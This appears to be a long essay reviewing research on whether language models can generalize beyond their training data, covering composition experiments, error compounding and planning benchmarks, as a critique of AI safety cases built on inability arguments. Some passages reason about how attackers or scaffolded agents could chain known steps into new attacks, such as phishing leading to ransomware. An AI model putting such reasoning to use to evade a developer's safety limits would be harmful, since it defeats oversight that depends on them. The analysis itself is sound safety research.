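Almost nobody who has studied the question defends the claim that language models only copy their training data. A model that only copied would resemble a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block, which holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a giant table of all possible exchanges. Millière and Buckner (2026) note in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that models do memorize some passages word for word, but they can memorize only a limited amount and demonstrably produce text that is absent from their training data.

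Millière and Buckner attribute a version of the second claim to more sophisticated sceptics. On this view, models succeed on tasks that are similar enough to their training examples and become unreliable elsewhere. There is evidence for this, since a superficial change in how a task is phrased can make a model's performance collapse. But "similar" is hard to define. Yousefzadeh observes that moving a cat from one side of a photograph to the other produces a very different image when distance is measured in pixels. Inserting the word "not" barely changes a text, though it may reverse the right answer. Someone who chooses the measure of distance after seeing the results can classify any success as close to the training data.

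*Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) treats distance more carefully. It starts with all the models of some class that agree perfectly on every text the training source could produce, then measures the largest disagreement between any two of them on texts up to a distance δ away. At δ = 0 the disagreement is zero, and this is interpolation. As δ grows, the training data determines less of what a model will do.

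Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) demonstrated such disagreement in an experiment reported in *Position*. They trained small language models on strings like "aabb", which obey two rules: there are as many a's as b's, and no a follows a b. They then gave the models openings that break the second rule, such as "abaa", which the training source could never produce. An ordinarily trained model still balanced the letters 43.7 percent of the time. Two other models had extra training, which encouraged one to balance the letters and discouraged the other. They did equally well on normal test data but scored very differently on the rule-breaking openings.

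So we can't infer from a model's training task, or from its success at that task, that it is incapable beyond its training data. The many papers on the "interpolation regime" don't support that conclusion either. As Reizinger and colleagues explain, the phrase means that a model has fitted its training data almost perfectly. Such a model could still behave in any way on other data.

The third and fourth claims depend on what counts as a part. In experiments with controlled data, models manage some new combinations and fail at others, but these experiments start with a fixed list of parts. Without such a list, the fourth claim can't be refuted, because any text can be described as a recombination of small enough parts. Even a book with new ideas, such as Darwin's On the Origin of Species, recombines the same 26 letters. A developer who wants to claim that a model cannot go beyond known techniques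 has to list those techniques before testing the model.

Ord's paper is about going beyond the data in a new direction, which Ord calls "hyperpolation". Ord defines extrapolation more narrowly than Balestriero and colleagues do, as going past the data in directions the data already contains. For example, someone who sees the curved patch of light that a lamp casts on a wall may work out that an invisible cone of light fills the room. This is hyperpolation because the wall is flat, so no amount of data from it includes the third dimension.

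In 2024, Ord thought generative models were poor at this, and he took their lack of new results in mathematics and science as suggestive evidence. This year's AI proofs have removed that evidence, although a new proof doesn't necessarily contain a new part.

Ord's other example is a bigger problem for safety cases that rely on a system's lack of imagination. Evolution produced eyes and wings without foresight, because mutation produced variants and natural selection preserved the useful ones. A software agent that can test its attempts could likewise find a technique it could not have thought of in advance.

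### Almost every long plan is new

A plan can easily be new even if every action in it is known. Suppose a field has 100 known actions, and a plan is an ordered list of ten of them, with repeats allowed. There are 100^10 = 10^20 possible plans. A large model's training corpus has on the order of 10^13 tokens. If it takes ten tokens to describe an action, a corpus of that size could hold only 10^11 plans, or one in a billion of the possible plans, even if it contained nothing but separate ten-step plans.

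A ten-step plan picked at random is therefore almost certainly not in the data, even though every step is familiar. A model that can put familiar steps in an unfamiliar order can produce vastly more plans than one that can only repeat plans from its data.

The count doesn't show whether a model can find the good plans. Most of the 10^20 plans are nonsense, such as icing a cake before mixing the batter. If one in a million works, that still leaves 10^14 working plans, at least a thousand times as many as the corpus could hold. A model needs some skill to find them, and how much it needs depends on how similar they are to the plans it has seen.

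A plan can also be a new sequence and still be very close to an old one. Changing one step of a ten-step plan gives 990 variants, so the plans within one change of the corpus make up at most about one in a million of all possible plans. The maximum share rises to about one in 2,300 within two changes and nearly 12 percent within three. Two people who agree on all the facts about a model could therefore disagree about whether it stays close to its data, because one allows one change and the other allows three.

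### A dilemma for the developer

The count shows how serious the tension is between the two premises of the interpolation argument. A few clear counterexamples are enough to refute a strict version of the claim, such as that models only copy their training data, and counterexamples to that version are common. The looser claim that models freely recombine known parts is much harder to refute, but it allows practically all of the 10^20 plans.

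Suppose an intruder sends a deceptive email, logs in to a company's network with a stolen password, finds the backups and encrypts everything. Public reports describe each of these steps. Only their order and their fit to that network might be new, and the attack would harm the company even if neither was.

A middle version of the claim may still be both true and useful. The most plausible candidate is a limit on the length of plans a model can complete. Suppose a model gets each step right 90 percent of the time, and a single mistake ruins the plan. If the mistakes are independent, it completes a ten-step plan 35 percent of the time and a fifty-step plan only 0.5 percent of the time, which looks like a real barrier to long operations.

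But an attacker who can try a thousand times should expect about five successes. If a scaffold can check each step and allow one retry, the success rate per step rises to 99 percent, and the model completes the fifty-step plan about 60 percent of the time. A limit on plan length might hold for one model with one set of tools, against one kind of harm. A developer could defend that limit with measurements, but this would be the standard inability argument. It would not cover strategies that nobody had thought to test, and covering those was the main attraction of the interpolation claim.

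A developer could also accept that models combine known techniques at any length and claim only that they don't invent new ones. This claim would help rule out a harm that no known technique can cause. The developer would then need specialists to confirm that known techniques can't cause the harm, even in combinations nobody has tried.

So the dilemma rules out dismissing all novel dangers at once on the grounds that models only interpolate, but it doesn't refute every argument from limited generalization.

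### Testing a claim about unseen data

Testing any of the limits in the table requires comparing a model's abilities with its training data, which outsiders rarely have. Even with complete access, the comparison gets harder as the claimed limit gets looser. A text search can show whether a model copied a passage. Checking whether it stayed close to its training data also requires looking for paraphrases, translations and the same method applied to a different problem. Checking whether it used only known parts requires recognizing each step in the data, however its author described it.

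Without access to the training data, defenders of the claim can explain away any result. They can say the data contained something similar if the model succeeds, and nothing similar if it fails. The commenter quoted earlier objected to Howard's explanations for this reason. By Bloomfield and Rushby's measure, such results give the claim no support.

Millière and Buckner describe the same problem in research on grammar. Training corpora are so large and varied that they contain almost every construction, so when a model handles a sentence correctly, it is difficult to tell whether it has generalized or was trained on something similar. Researchers respond by building artificial datasets with deliberate gaps. A word might appear only as the subject of a sentence in training and only as the object in the test, or the training sentences might have one or two levels of nesting and the test sentences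 more. The researchers then know exactly what is new to the model, but they have usually had to train a small model from scratch to be sure of this, and applying the result to a commercial model needs a separate justification.

Evaluators can instead test the commercial model on problems that they invented after its training ended. This guarantees that the exact problems were not in the training data, but similar ones may have been. For example, a randomly generated ten-step task is almost certainly a new sequence, but it may be only two changes away from a worked example on some forum.

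Only the developer can search the training data, and it also bears the burden of proof. A safety case that relies on the interpolation claim should therefore include a search that outside reviewers can repeat, and the search should cover synthetic text and the model's own rewarded attempts.

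## When do models combine skills they have not seen combined, and when do they fail?

Researchers can test directly whether a model recombines what it has learned by training it on artificial data with deliberate gaps. They choose a few simple operations, train the model on some combinations of them, and test it on combinations they held back. A model that solves these shows compositional generalization, the ability to solve an unseen problem by combining skills learned separately. The individual operations are called atomic skills.

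In experiments like this, models have both failed almost completely and clearly succeeded, sometimes on tasks that look very similar. The results depend mostly on what the training contained and whether the model could write out its steps.

### Failures on new combinations

*Faith and Fate* (2023), by Nouha Dziri and colleagues, is an early and much-cited report of failure. It represents each run of an algorithm as a graph of intermediate results to measure a problem's complexity. According to *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), by He, Li and colleagues, *Faith and Fate* showed that a model's performance can degrade as the composition becomes more complex. The 2023 paper predates today's reasoning models, so it is better evidence about where the debate started than about current systems.

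Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) reported a starker result in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* They built an artificial world in which two main operations apply to strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so that APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so that APPLE becomes PPLEA. Two operations allow four two-step sequences. The researchers trained models on some of these sequences, with the intermediate result written out, and tested them on others.

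The models produced a perfect solution every time on pairs of operations from the training data. When the researchers trained a model on three of the four pairs and tested it on the fourth, moving the first letter twice, accuracy fell to 0.01 percent. The written intermediate step was always right but the final answer almost never was, apparently because the model reused the most similar pair it had seen. In another test, a model trained on the two operations in one order was asked to apply them in the reverse order. It got every intermediate step wrong but every final answer right, because both orders produce the same string.

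The models were also sensitive to length and format. After training on four-letter strings, they failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or dropping a letter so that the result had four. Models trained on problems with a fixed number of steps failed on problems with more or fewer steps. A stray token in the question also lowered accuracy, especially when it appeared among the letters or the names of the operations.

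Most of these models were small. Zhao and colleagues trained models from scratch with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They found similar trends when they fine-tuned two existing models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters.

They also offer a theorem in support of their view. If B is the largest possible error on one problem, n the number of training examples and Δ the distance between the training and test distributions on a scale from 0 to 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

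test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

The theorem only gives an upper bound on the error, so it doesn't prove that error grows with distance from the training data. When the test problems never occur in training, as with the missing fourth pair, Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2B. The error can never exceed B, so the theorem is compatible with both total failure and perfect success, and the case for the "mirage" rests on the experiments.

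The experiments show that a model can know both steps and be unable to combine them. But three pairs are very little to learn from. A model that memorizes the three pairs fits the data just as well as one that learns to follow any two instructions in turn.

The failure was also easy to fix. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the models on data in which about 15 of every 100,000 examples showed the missing combination, the models quickly learned it. The researchers take this as further evidence that models depend on having seen similar patterns. That seems right, but it is a problem for a developer who wants to rely on the failure in a safety case, because anyone able to fine-tune the model could remove it with very little data.

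### How many combinations must a model see?

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, give this question a precise form. In their basic task a model reads three symbols and has to produce a fourth:

t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃)

The functions f₁ and f₂ are random lookup tables, so the model can't exploit any regularity such as the rules of arithmetic. It also never sees the intermediate result of f₁.

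A model can still infer the outputs for some combinations it has not seen. Suppose the pairs (red, square) and (blue, circle) have the same intermediate result, so they lead to the same output whenever the third symbol is the same. A model may learn that the pairs are interchangeable. If it later learns the output for (red, square, large), it can infer the output for (blue, circle, large). Chang and colleagues call two such fragments functionally k-equivalent if they lead to the same output in at least k shared contexts and to different outputs in none. The coverage of a dataset is then everything one can reach from the training examples by a chain of substitutions between equivalent fragments.

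Under this definition, a model that relies only on such substitutions should do no better than guessing outside the coverage. In the experiments, accuracy there stayed at about one in 50, which is chance level with 50 possible symbols, however long training continued.

Coverage by the training data was necessary for a model to solve a new combination, but it was not enough. With 5,000 training examples, at least one shared context already covered every test combination that used familiar lookups, so an ideal learner could have solved them all, but actual models needed more examples. When Chang and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model on 10,000 examples, it learned combinations with many supporting contexts fairly soon but lagged on those with few, even over 50,000 passes through the data. Complete success came rather suddenly at about 20,000 examples, roughly a third of the 61,000 possible combinations.

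A third sounds like a lot, and a developer might take comfort in it. But the share falls as the world gets larger. Chang and colleagues prove that with n symbols, a learner of this kind needs on the order of n^c examples (ignoring logarithmic factors), where

c = 2.5 − 0.5/k

The measured exponent was 2.26, close to the value for k = 2. Doubling the number of symbols therefore multiplies the data required by about 4.8, while the number of possible inputs grows eightfold. With enough symbols, even this narrow form of pattern matching covers far more combinations than the training data contains.

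The exponent barely changed between models of 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters, so larger models did not need less data. The models also did badly with almost any amount of data when Chang and colleagues changed the task so that the second symbol mattered twice, once inside f₁ and once directly in f₂. Two pairs with the same intermediate result were then interchangeable only if they also shared their second symbol. After training on 50,000 of the 61,000 combinations, the models still did not generalize fully. One reached 96 percent after 36,000 passes, but it seemed to store a separate version of each intermediate result for each value of the second symbol. Chang and colleagues suggest that this difficulty may partly explain why language models struggle with complex planning problems, which often require using the same fact more than once.

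The random tables make the experiment well controlled but also unusually hard. Chang and colleagues point out that a model can generalize beyond the coverage boundary if it learns a general property of an operation, for example that the order of two numbers doesn't matter in addition, or if the same operation recurs at several places in a problem. Most real skills have regularities of this kind. The coverage boundary limits one way of generalizing, and showing that a commercial model has no other would take a separate argument.

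Work on images suggests that the main condition is the variety of combinations in the training data. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied the amount of data separately from the number of different combinations in it. Success on new combinations depended on this variety, and adding data alone was not enough. They also proved that if a model represents each concept as a separate part that it adds to the others, a few observed combinations are enough for perfect generalization. Existing image models did better than chance but not perfectly, which suggests that they have this structure only in part.

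Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) found that, with sufficient coverage, more data and larger models led to success on task combinations that the models had not seen. He and colleagues also report that size helps once coverage is sufficient. This fits the results above fairly well. A model trained on three combinations can fit them without treating its operations as separate parts, but for a model trained on thousands, separating the operations may be the easiest way to fit them all.

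### Training on combined tasks

Developers train models on finished examples and also with reinforcement learning. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new skills or only makes it use its existing ones more often. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* with 25 functions that transform strings, for example by removing the vowels or repeating every character. They gave the functions meaningless names, such as func_16, so that a model could not guess from the name what a function did.

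Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on correct solutions for single functions. They removed the definitions from the questions, so the model had to memorize what each function does. Then they used reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct final answers. They split the functions into two groups, trained on one and tested on the other.

A model trained by reinforcement learning on single functions learned almost nothing about combining them. Its accuracy reached about 90 percent on single functions but stayed below 25 percent when one function was nested in another, and close to zero with three or more. When the training included problems with two nested functions, accuracy on three rose from 5 to about 30 percent, and on four from 1 to 15 percent. The model had not trained on problems with three or more nested functions, or on any combination of the functions used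 in the test.

The training method mattered as well as the data. Yuan and colleagues also tried rejection fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate its own correct solutions, on the same two-function problems. That model scored 15 percent on new two-function problems and never more than 2.6 percent on three-function problems, compared with 64 and 27 percent for the model trained with reinforcement learning. On three-function problems, the other models mostly ignored or misread the nesting. After reinforcement learning on two-function problems, the model never ignored the nesting, and its main error was carrying out a single function incorrectly.

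With five nested functions, the trained model's lead over the original model grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 points with roughly a thousand. This is evidence against the sceptics' reply that the original model could perhaps have found the same answers with enough attempts. If that were so, the lead should have shrunk as both models got more attempts, as it did on the easy problems. Learning to combine string functions also helped with Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to hit a target. Accuracy on three-number puzzles rose from about 17 to 35 percent, but only in a model that already had the basic skills for the puzzle. A model without those skills failed completely.

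Llama may still have been trained on something similar originally, so a cleaner test starts with a model whose entire training data is known. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes such a setting, in which a model learns simple rules for rewriting strings of symbols and researchers can check every rewrite against the grammar. One useful new strategy here is to compress several rewrites into one valid step. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports that, in a setting of this kind, reinforcement learning solved held-out problems that the original model rarely solved, even when given far more attempts. Rejection fine-tuning improved results at first, but the gains then levelled off.

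The gains are sometimes smaller. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) tried the method with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on four established tests of composition. One of these, SCAN, asks a model to turn commands such as "jump twice and turn left" into a sequence of actions. On a version that tests lengths beyond those in the training data, reinforcement learning raised Llama's accuracy from 12 to 23 percent at best, and no model reached 25 percent. Fu and Liu also found that the advantage over ordinary fine-tuning mostly disappeared when the models could make several attempts. The sceptics' explanation therefore fits the results on these tests quite well.

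In *OMEGA* (2025), models learned two mathematical skills separately through reinforcement learning, often scoring above 69 percent on each, but in almost all cases they failed when a problem required both. Yuan and colleagues think their own results may explain this, because the training in *OMEGA* gave the models no reason to practise combining skills. Yuan and colleagues' model also failed to combine functions when it had practised only single ones.

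*Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with the findings of Yuan and colleagues. Its experiment used chains of algebra problems, where each answer feeds into the next problem. When the initial fine-tuning included some two-part chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. When it included none, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, although the model could solve the individual parts. Yuan and colleagues succeeded even though their initial fine-tuning included no combinations.

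Reinforcement learning can only strengthen something that the model occasionally gets right, which may be part of the explanation. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs of functions, which their model could already solve with enough attempts, whereas the algebra model was trained on chains of three or more from the start. Llama's training data also almost certainly included a lot of code with nested functions. If this explanation is right, a model needs some ability to combine skills before reinforcement learning can improve it, and a modern model trained on most of the internet probably has that ability.

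He and colleagues made the most direct comparison between training models on single operations and training them on sequences of operations. The operations acted on data structures, which are ways of organizing information in a program, such as lists and search trees. One group of models trained on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, and another on sequences in which each operation acts on the result of the last. The researchers trained all the models on problems of size 5 to 10 and tested them on sizes up to 30.

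Training on single operations improved the models at those operations but helped little with sequences, whereas training on sequences improved both. The gap between the two kinds of training was small when a task repeated one operation, larger when it switched between insertion and deletion, and largest when it split into branches whose results had to be combined at the end. On the branching tasks, the models were almost perfect at the single steps, but as the problems grew, those trained only on single steps soon fell to nearly zero on the whole task. Models trained on whole tasks did much better, though they also declined sharply. He and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small trial with software tools, where a request required either one tool call or several.

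Practice with whole tasks helped the models only modestly when a new task required a kind of computation they had not practised, such as working in several dimensions.

A developer could cite these failures in a safety case only if its own model's training resembled the training that produced them, and usually it won't. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) describes it as common practice to train a model as a coding agent on difficult programming tasks, which teaches the model to combine steps. The experiments therefore give most reason to expect failure in domains where nobody has trained a model on complete tasks, though even there Yuan and colleagues found some transfer from an unrelated domain.

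### Answers with and without written steps

Most of these experiments let the model work through a problem in writing. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026) measured how much difference that makes. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to perform five operations on sequences of Greek letters: reverse the sequence, swap letters in fixed pairs, duplicate each letter, remove adjacent duplicates, and move the first letter to the end. They then tested it on chains of three, five, seven and nine operations.

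They compared three training sets, each with about 5,000 single steps in total. The first contained only single operations, the second only chains of three operations, and the third a mixture of chains of three and five. They ran the comparison twice, once with models that learned from solutions with intermediate steps and wrote out such steps in the test, and once with models that learned to give the final answer directly.

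| Written steps? | Training examples | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Single operations | 92% | 63% | 36% | 22% |
| Yes | Chains of 3 | 99% | 96% | 89% | 79% |
| Yes | Chains of 3 and 5 | 100% | 98% | 94% | 90% |
| No | Single operations | 11% | 7% | 3% | 1% |
| No | Chains of 3 | 76% | 30% | 11% | 5% |
| No | Chains of 3 and 5 | 51% | 27% | 12% | 6% |

Five operations can form nearly two million different nine-step chains, but the mixed training set contained 1,333 chains, none longer than five steps. The model that wrote out its steps still solved 90 percent of the nine-step problems, compared with 6 percent for the model that answered directly.

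Liang and colleagues also tested whether a model could use an operation in long chains after seeing it only on its own. They left one operation out of all the multi-step examples. Models that wrote out their steps scored between 67 and 87 percent on nine-step problems, depending on which operation was left out. The highest score was for reversing the sequence, where models that answered directly scored only 6 percent.

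A model that answers directly has to do all nine operations at once, in a combination it has probably never seen. If it instead writes down the result of the first operation, that result becomes part of its input, and the next operation is again a familiar one-step problem. Liang and colleagues prove that the error on the whole task is at most a constant times the sum of the errors on the single steps, where the constant depends on the length of each step's output but not on the number of steps. So a model can be reliable on a task absent from its training data if it is reliable enough on every step.

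The written steps have to contain what the next step needs. In the successful format, the model copied out the remaining operations and the current sequence after every step. When Liang and colleagues removed this record, average accuracy fell from 85 to 68 percent on seven-step problems but hardly fell on three-step problems. Chang and colleagues also found that written steps reduced the data required. In a task with three lookups in a row, doubling the number of symbols multiplied the necessary data by about 6 without written steps and by about 3.4 with them. Written steps also made the task in which one symbol mattered twice easier, but the models still did not master it.

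The models of Zhao and colleagues also wrote out their steps, yet they failed on problems with only two. They had learned their operations only inside fixed pairs, so they had no separate steps to reuse. Liang and colleagues started with a model that already had broad training, taught it each operation in many contexts, and gave it a format in which every step looked the same. Their model that had seen only single operations solved 92 percent of the three-step problems.

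### New tasks made of familiar calls

Written steps pile up in long tasks. An ordinary agent puts its whole history into the prompt at every turn, so after a few hundred actions the prompt may look like nothing in the training data, even if the next action is easy. Zhang and colleagues propose to solve this in the scaffold, which they call a harness. The harness would keep each call to the model "locally in-distribution", meaning that the call receives a familiar kind of problem, even when the task as a whole is new.

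The harness they favour, the Recursive Language Model, keeps the long material outside the prompt. The main model writes a short program that cuts the material into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh copy of a model, and combines the answers. To count the complaints among ten thousand customer messages, for example, the program sends out small batches for labelling and adds up the results. With eighty thousand messages, the same program sends out more batches, but no single call gets harder.

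Zhang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, with and without a harness, on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions up to 64 times longer. In the most extreme case, the training texts had at most 64,000 tokens and the test texts had between two and four million. Without the harness, the model often learned the short tasks better, but less of the improvement carried over to the long ones. With the harness, results on the long tasks rose along with results on the short ones. The harness also helped when the subject changed but the method stayed the same, for example from finding texts with a similar style to finding similar mathematical problems.

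A harness does not do this automatically. A more conventional one, whose model learned to read fixed portions of the data or write out long lists itself, did well on some tasks and transferred poorly on others. The approach also requires a task that can be split into parts that a model can handle separately.

These results are weaker evidence about new plans than they may appear. The main model's programs for the long tasks closely resembled successful programs from its training, so it was applying a known plan to a larger or different problem. Zhang and colleagues also use "in-distribution" loosely, to mean any prompt a model can reasonably respond to. They checked whether the models solved the small problems, not whether the training data contained such problems, so the experiment can't show whether a single call ever goes beyond interpolation.

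A safety case has to cover the model together with its scaffold. Even if every call to the model stays close to its training data, the whole system may complete tasks far outside that data. Showing that the model alone fails on long inputs therefore doesn't show that the system will fail on them too.

### How errors add up over a long chain

Long tasks are hard even for a system that has no trouble combining skills. The earlier figures for ten-step and fifty-step plans came from a simple formula. If a system gets each of n steps right with probability p, as long as everything before it was right, the probabilities multiply, and its chance of completing the whole task is

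P(success) = pⁿ

A system that gets each step right with probability p = 0.95 completes 32 steps in a row only 19 percent of the time. At p = 0.99, it does so 72 percent of the time. The two systems would look almost equally good on single steps, but someone who saw only the long task might conclude that only one of them could plan.

The chance of completing a task drops to one half when the task reaches ln 0.5 / ln p steps, where p is the chance of getting each step right. That is between 13 and 14 steps at p = 0.95, about 69 at p = 0.99 and nearly 700 at p = 0.999. If the error rate per step falls by some factor, this length grows by about the same factor. Steady progress on single steps can therefore take a system from failing at nearly all long tasks to completing most of them.

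The formula assumes that p stays the same, but Liang and colleagues' results show that it may not. Their model trained on single operations solved 92 percent of three-step problems. A nine-step problem is as long as three of these in a row, so a constant p would predict 0.92 × 0.92 × 0.92, or about 78 percent. The model solved 22 percent. Individual steps evidently became less reliable in longer chains, perhaps because the record of the task was longer than any in training and because duplicating letters makes the sequences longer. With a few short chains in the training data, most of this added unreliability disappeared.

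He and colleagues have a result that helps to explain such losses. Let ε be the error rate on isolated steps, weighted as they occur in training. Then

P(failure) ≤ C × ε

where C measures how much more often the situations in a long task arise there than in the training on isolated steps. If the two match perfectly, C equals the number of steps, and the bound is close to what the power formula gives for small error rates. If the long task leads into situations that are rare in training, C is larger. If it leads into situations that never occur there, such as a choice between several branches, the bound no longer applies, and even a perfect score on isolated steps guarantees nothing.

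The formula can also be too pessimistic, because it treats the first mistake as final. This is true in an example Liang et al. construct, where a single error leaves a mark in the record that every later step copies. He et al. assume something similar in one part of their analysis. Neither paper measures how often a model notices and repairs a mistake, though such repairs are common in ordinary work, as when a programmer fixes code that has failed a test.

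The earlier example of a scaffold that allows one retry assumed that it catches every mistake. Suppose instead that the system catches only a share d of its mistakes but can repeat the step as often as necessary, with the same chance of success each time. Call its eventual reliability on that step r. Either it succeeds at once, or it makes a mistake, catches it and starts again, so r = p + (1 − p) × d × r. Solving for r gives

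r = p / (1 − (1 − p)d)

With p = 0.95 and d = 0.8, r is about 0.99. Catching four out of five mistakes therefore raises the chance of completing 32 steps from 19 to 72 percent, about as much as making one-fifth as many mistakes would.

Recovery requires a sign that something went wrong and a way to undo it. Software usually provides both, since a program that crashes can run again. But an intruder who sets off an alarm may not get a second chance. Retrying a step also helps little if the model lacks the skill for it, because the new attempt will probably fail for the same reason.

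Mistakes may also cluster in certain tasks. Suppose a system never errs on half of its tasks and errs in one step out of ten on the other half. Its average reliability per step is 0.95, for which the formula predicts 19 percent success over 32 steps, but it completes about 52 percent of the tasks, nearly all from the easy half. An attacker who can choose among many targets would care about the easy half rather than the average.

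When a model fails at a long task, a developer can't yet conclude that it is unable to combine the steps. The developer would need to measure how often the model gets single steps right in the situations where the long task requires them, and then how success falls as the task gets longer. If success falls about as fast as pⁿ, where p is the success rate on one step and n is the number of steps, the model can combine the steps but makes occasional mistakes. More attempts, better checking or a slightly better model will then be enough to complete the task. Zhao and colleagues found a different kind of failure. Their models had mastered both operations in other pairs but still failed when a problem combined them in a new way. Repeated attempts would have helped those models little, but a few examples of the missing pair were enough.

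## Can models plan in problems unlike those they were trained on?

In most of the composition experiments, the problem specified which operations to perform and in what order. In planning, the model has to find the sequence itself. A planning problem has a starting state, a goal, and a set of actions, with rules for when each action is legal and what it changes. A plan is a sequence of legal actions that leads from the starting state to the goal.

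A model could solve many planning problems by remembering similar ones, so researchers have tried disguising the problems, making them larger than any in the training data, and withholding the rules.

### Blocksworld in disguise

The classic test problem is Blocksworld, in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks and can lift only the top block of a stack. Suppose C sits on A, B stands alone, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Someone who starts by clearing A and putting it on B will have to undo that step, because B can't move onto C while A is on top of it. The right order is to put C on the table, then B on C, then A on B.

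Blocksworld is decades old, and the web has many worked examples. Researchers disguise it by replacing every name with a random string, so "pick up" might become "xqv" and "on the table" "brl". The prompt still defines what each action does, so the logic is unchanged and a classical planner (a conventional search program) does exactly as well. A model that depends on memorized solutions should do much worse.

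Early language models often failed even without the disguise. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, traced the change since then. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight planning domains from a 2023 competition. The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, whereas PlanBench, a widely used older test, uses at most five. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan.

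| System | Solved, ordinary names (of 360) | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 |

GPT-4.1 solved no tasks once the familiar words were removed, which fits the sceptics' prediction. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from early 2026, solved only 14 fewer tasks without those words than with them.

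Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognized four of the eight domains by their structure despite the disguise, for instance identifying the box-pushing game Sokoban. It never recognized the other four, where the disguise reduced the number of tasks it solved from 141 to 134, or 5 percent. In the domains it did recognize, the number fell by 7 percent. Recognition therefore doesn't seem to explain its success.

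Some of the plans ran to hundreds of steps, but long plans can be repetitive. The models did best in domains where the same few actions recur. In Rovers, Gemini solved only 16 of the 45 tasks, while one classical planner solved 34. In Blocksworld, Gemini often used the well-known strategy of moving every block to the table and then rebuilding the towers. Corrêa and colleagues have shown that a model can apply a general method to large new problems described in meaningless words, but not that it invented the method.

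Some models now get nearly perfect scores on the older PlanBench. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini-3-flash averaged 97 percent without help on four sets of tasks, including disguised Blocksworld. GPT-5.4 did much worse alone, but with a scaffold of planning agents it solved every task in three of the sets and more than 90 percent in the fourth.

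### "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, Apple, June 2025) is the best-known evidence that models can't plan. It tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made larger step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there. The other two were Blocksworld and a puzzle about swapping rows of checkers.

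The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size, around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. Near that size, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of their token budget left. They failed at about the same size even when the prompt contained the full solution algorithm.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, raised three main objections.

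One objection was that some of the puzzles had no solution. River Crossing with six or more pairs is impossible if the boat holds only three people, but Shojaee and colleagues had counted the models' answers to these puzzles as failures. The objection is correct, and the revised Apple paper leaves those cases out. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models mostly failed with three pairs anyway, which can be solved in 11 moves.

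That smaller failure depended on the model. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles. Gemini had little trouble with the two-person boat that the Apple team used for three pairs. It reliably took 100 pairs across in a four-person boat, but struggled with four or five pairs in a three-person boat.

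The length of a plan is a poor measure of how hard it is to find. If the boat holds four, one pair can stay aboard and ferry the others across one pair at a time. Moving a hundred pairs this way takes 197 crossings, but the plan fits in one sentence. If the boat holds three, there is no such routine, and few sequences of crossings work.

Lawsen also objected that the models ran out of room for their answers, or stopped early because they expected to. This may be true of the largest towers, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those with more than 12 disks. But it doesn't explain the collapse at eight disks, which take 255 moves to solve. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, that is about 2,550 tokens, and the models had 64,000. Their first illegal move typically came at around move 40. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time and still saw failures at about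 eight disks.

The last objection was that models could solve the Tower of Hanoi if they were allowed to answer with a program. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they almost always got it right in a small number of trials. But the standard program is in many textbooks, so this is weak evidence that models can find new plans. It shows that the models knew the method but failed to carry it out themselves over hundreds of moves. This also fits the fact that giving them the algorithm didn't help.

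The Tower of Hanoi result therefore mostly reflects careful execution. Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools because they wanted to study the models' own reasoning. A safety case can't exclude tools if the deployed system can run code.

Shojaee and colleagues' comparison between puzzles bears more directly on interpolation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing. They suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so few appeared in the models' training data. This is plausible, but they couldn't check it because they had no access to that data.

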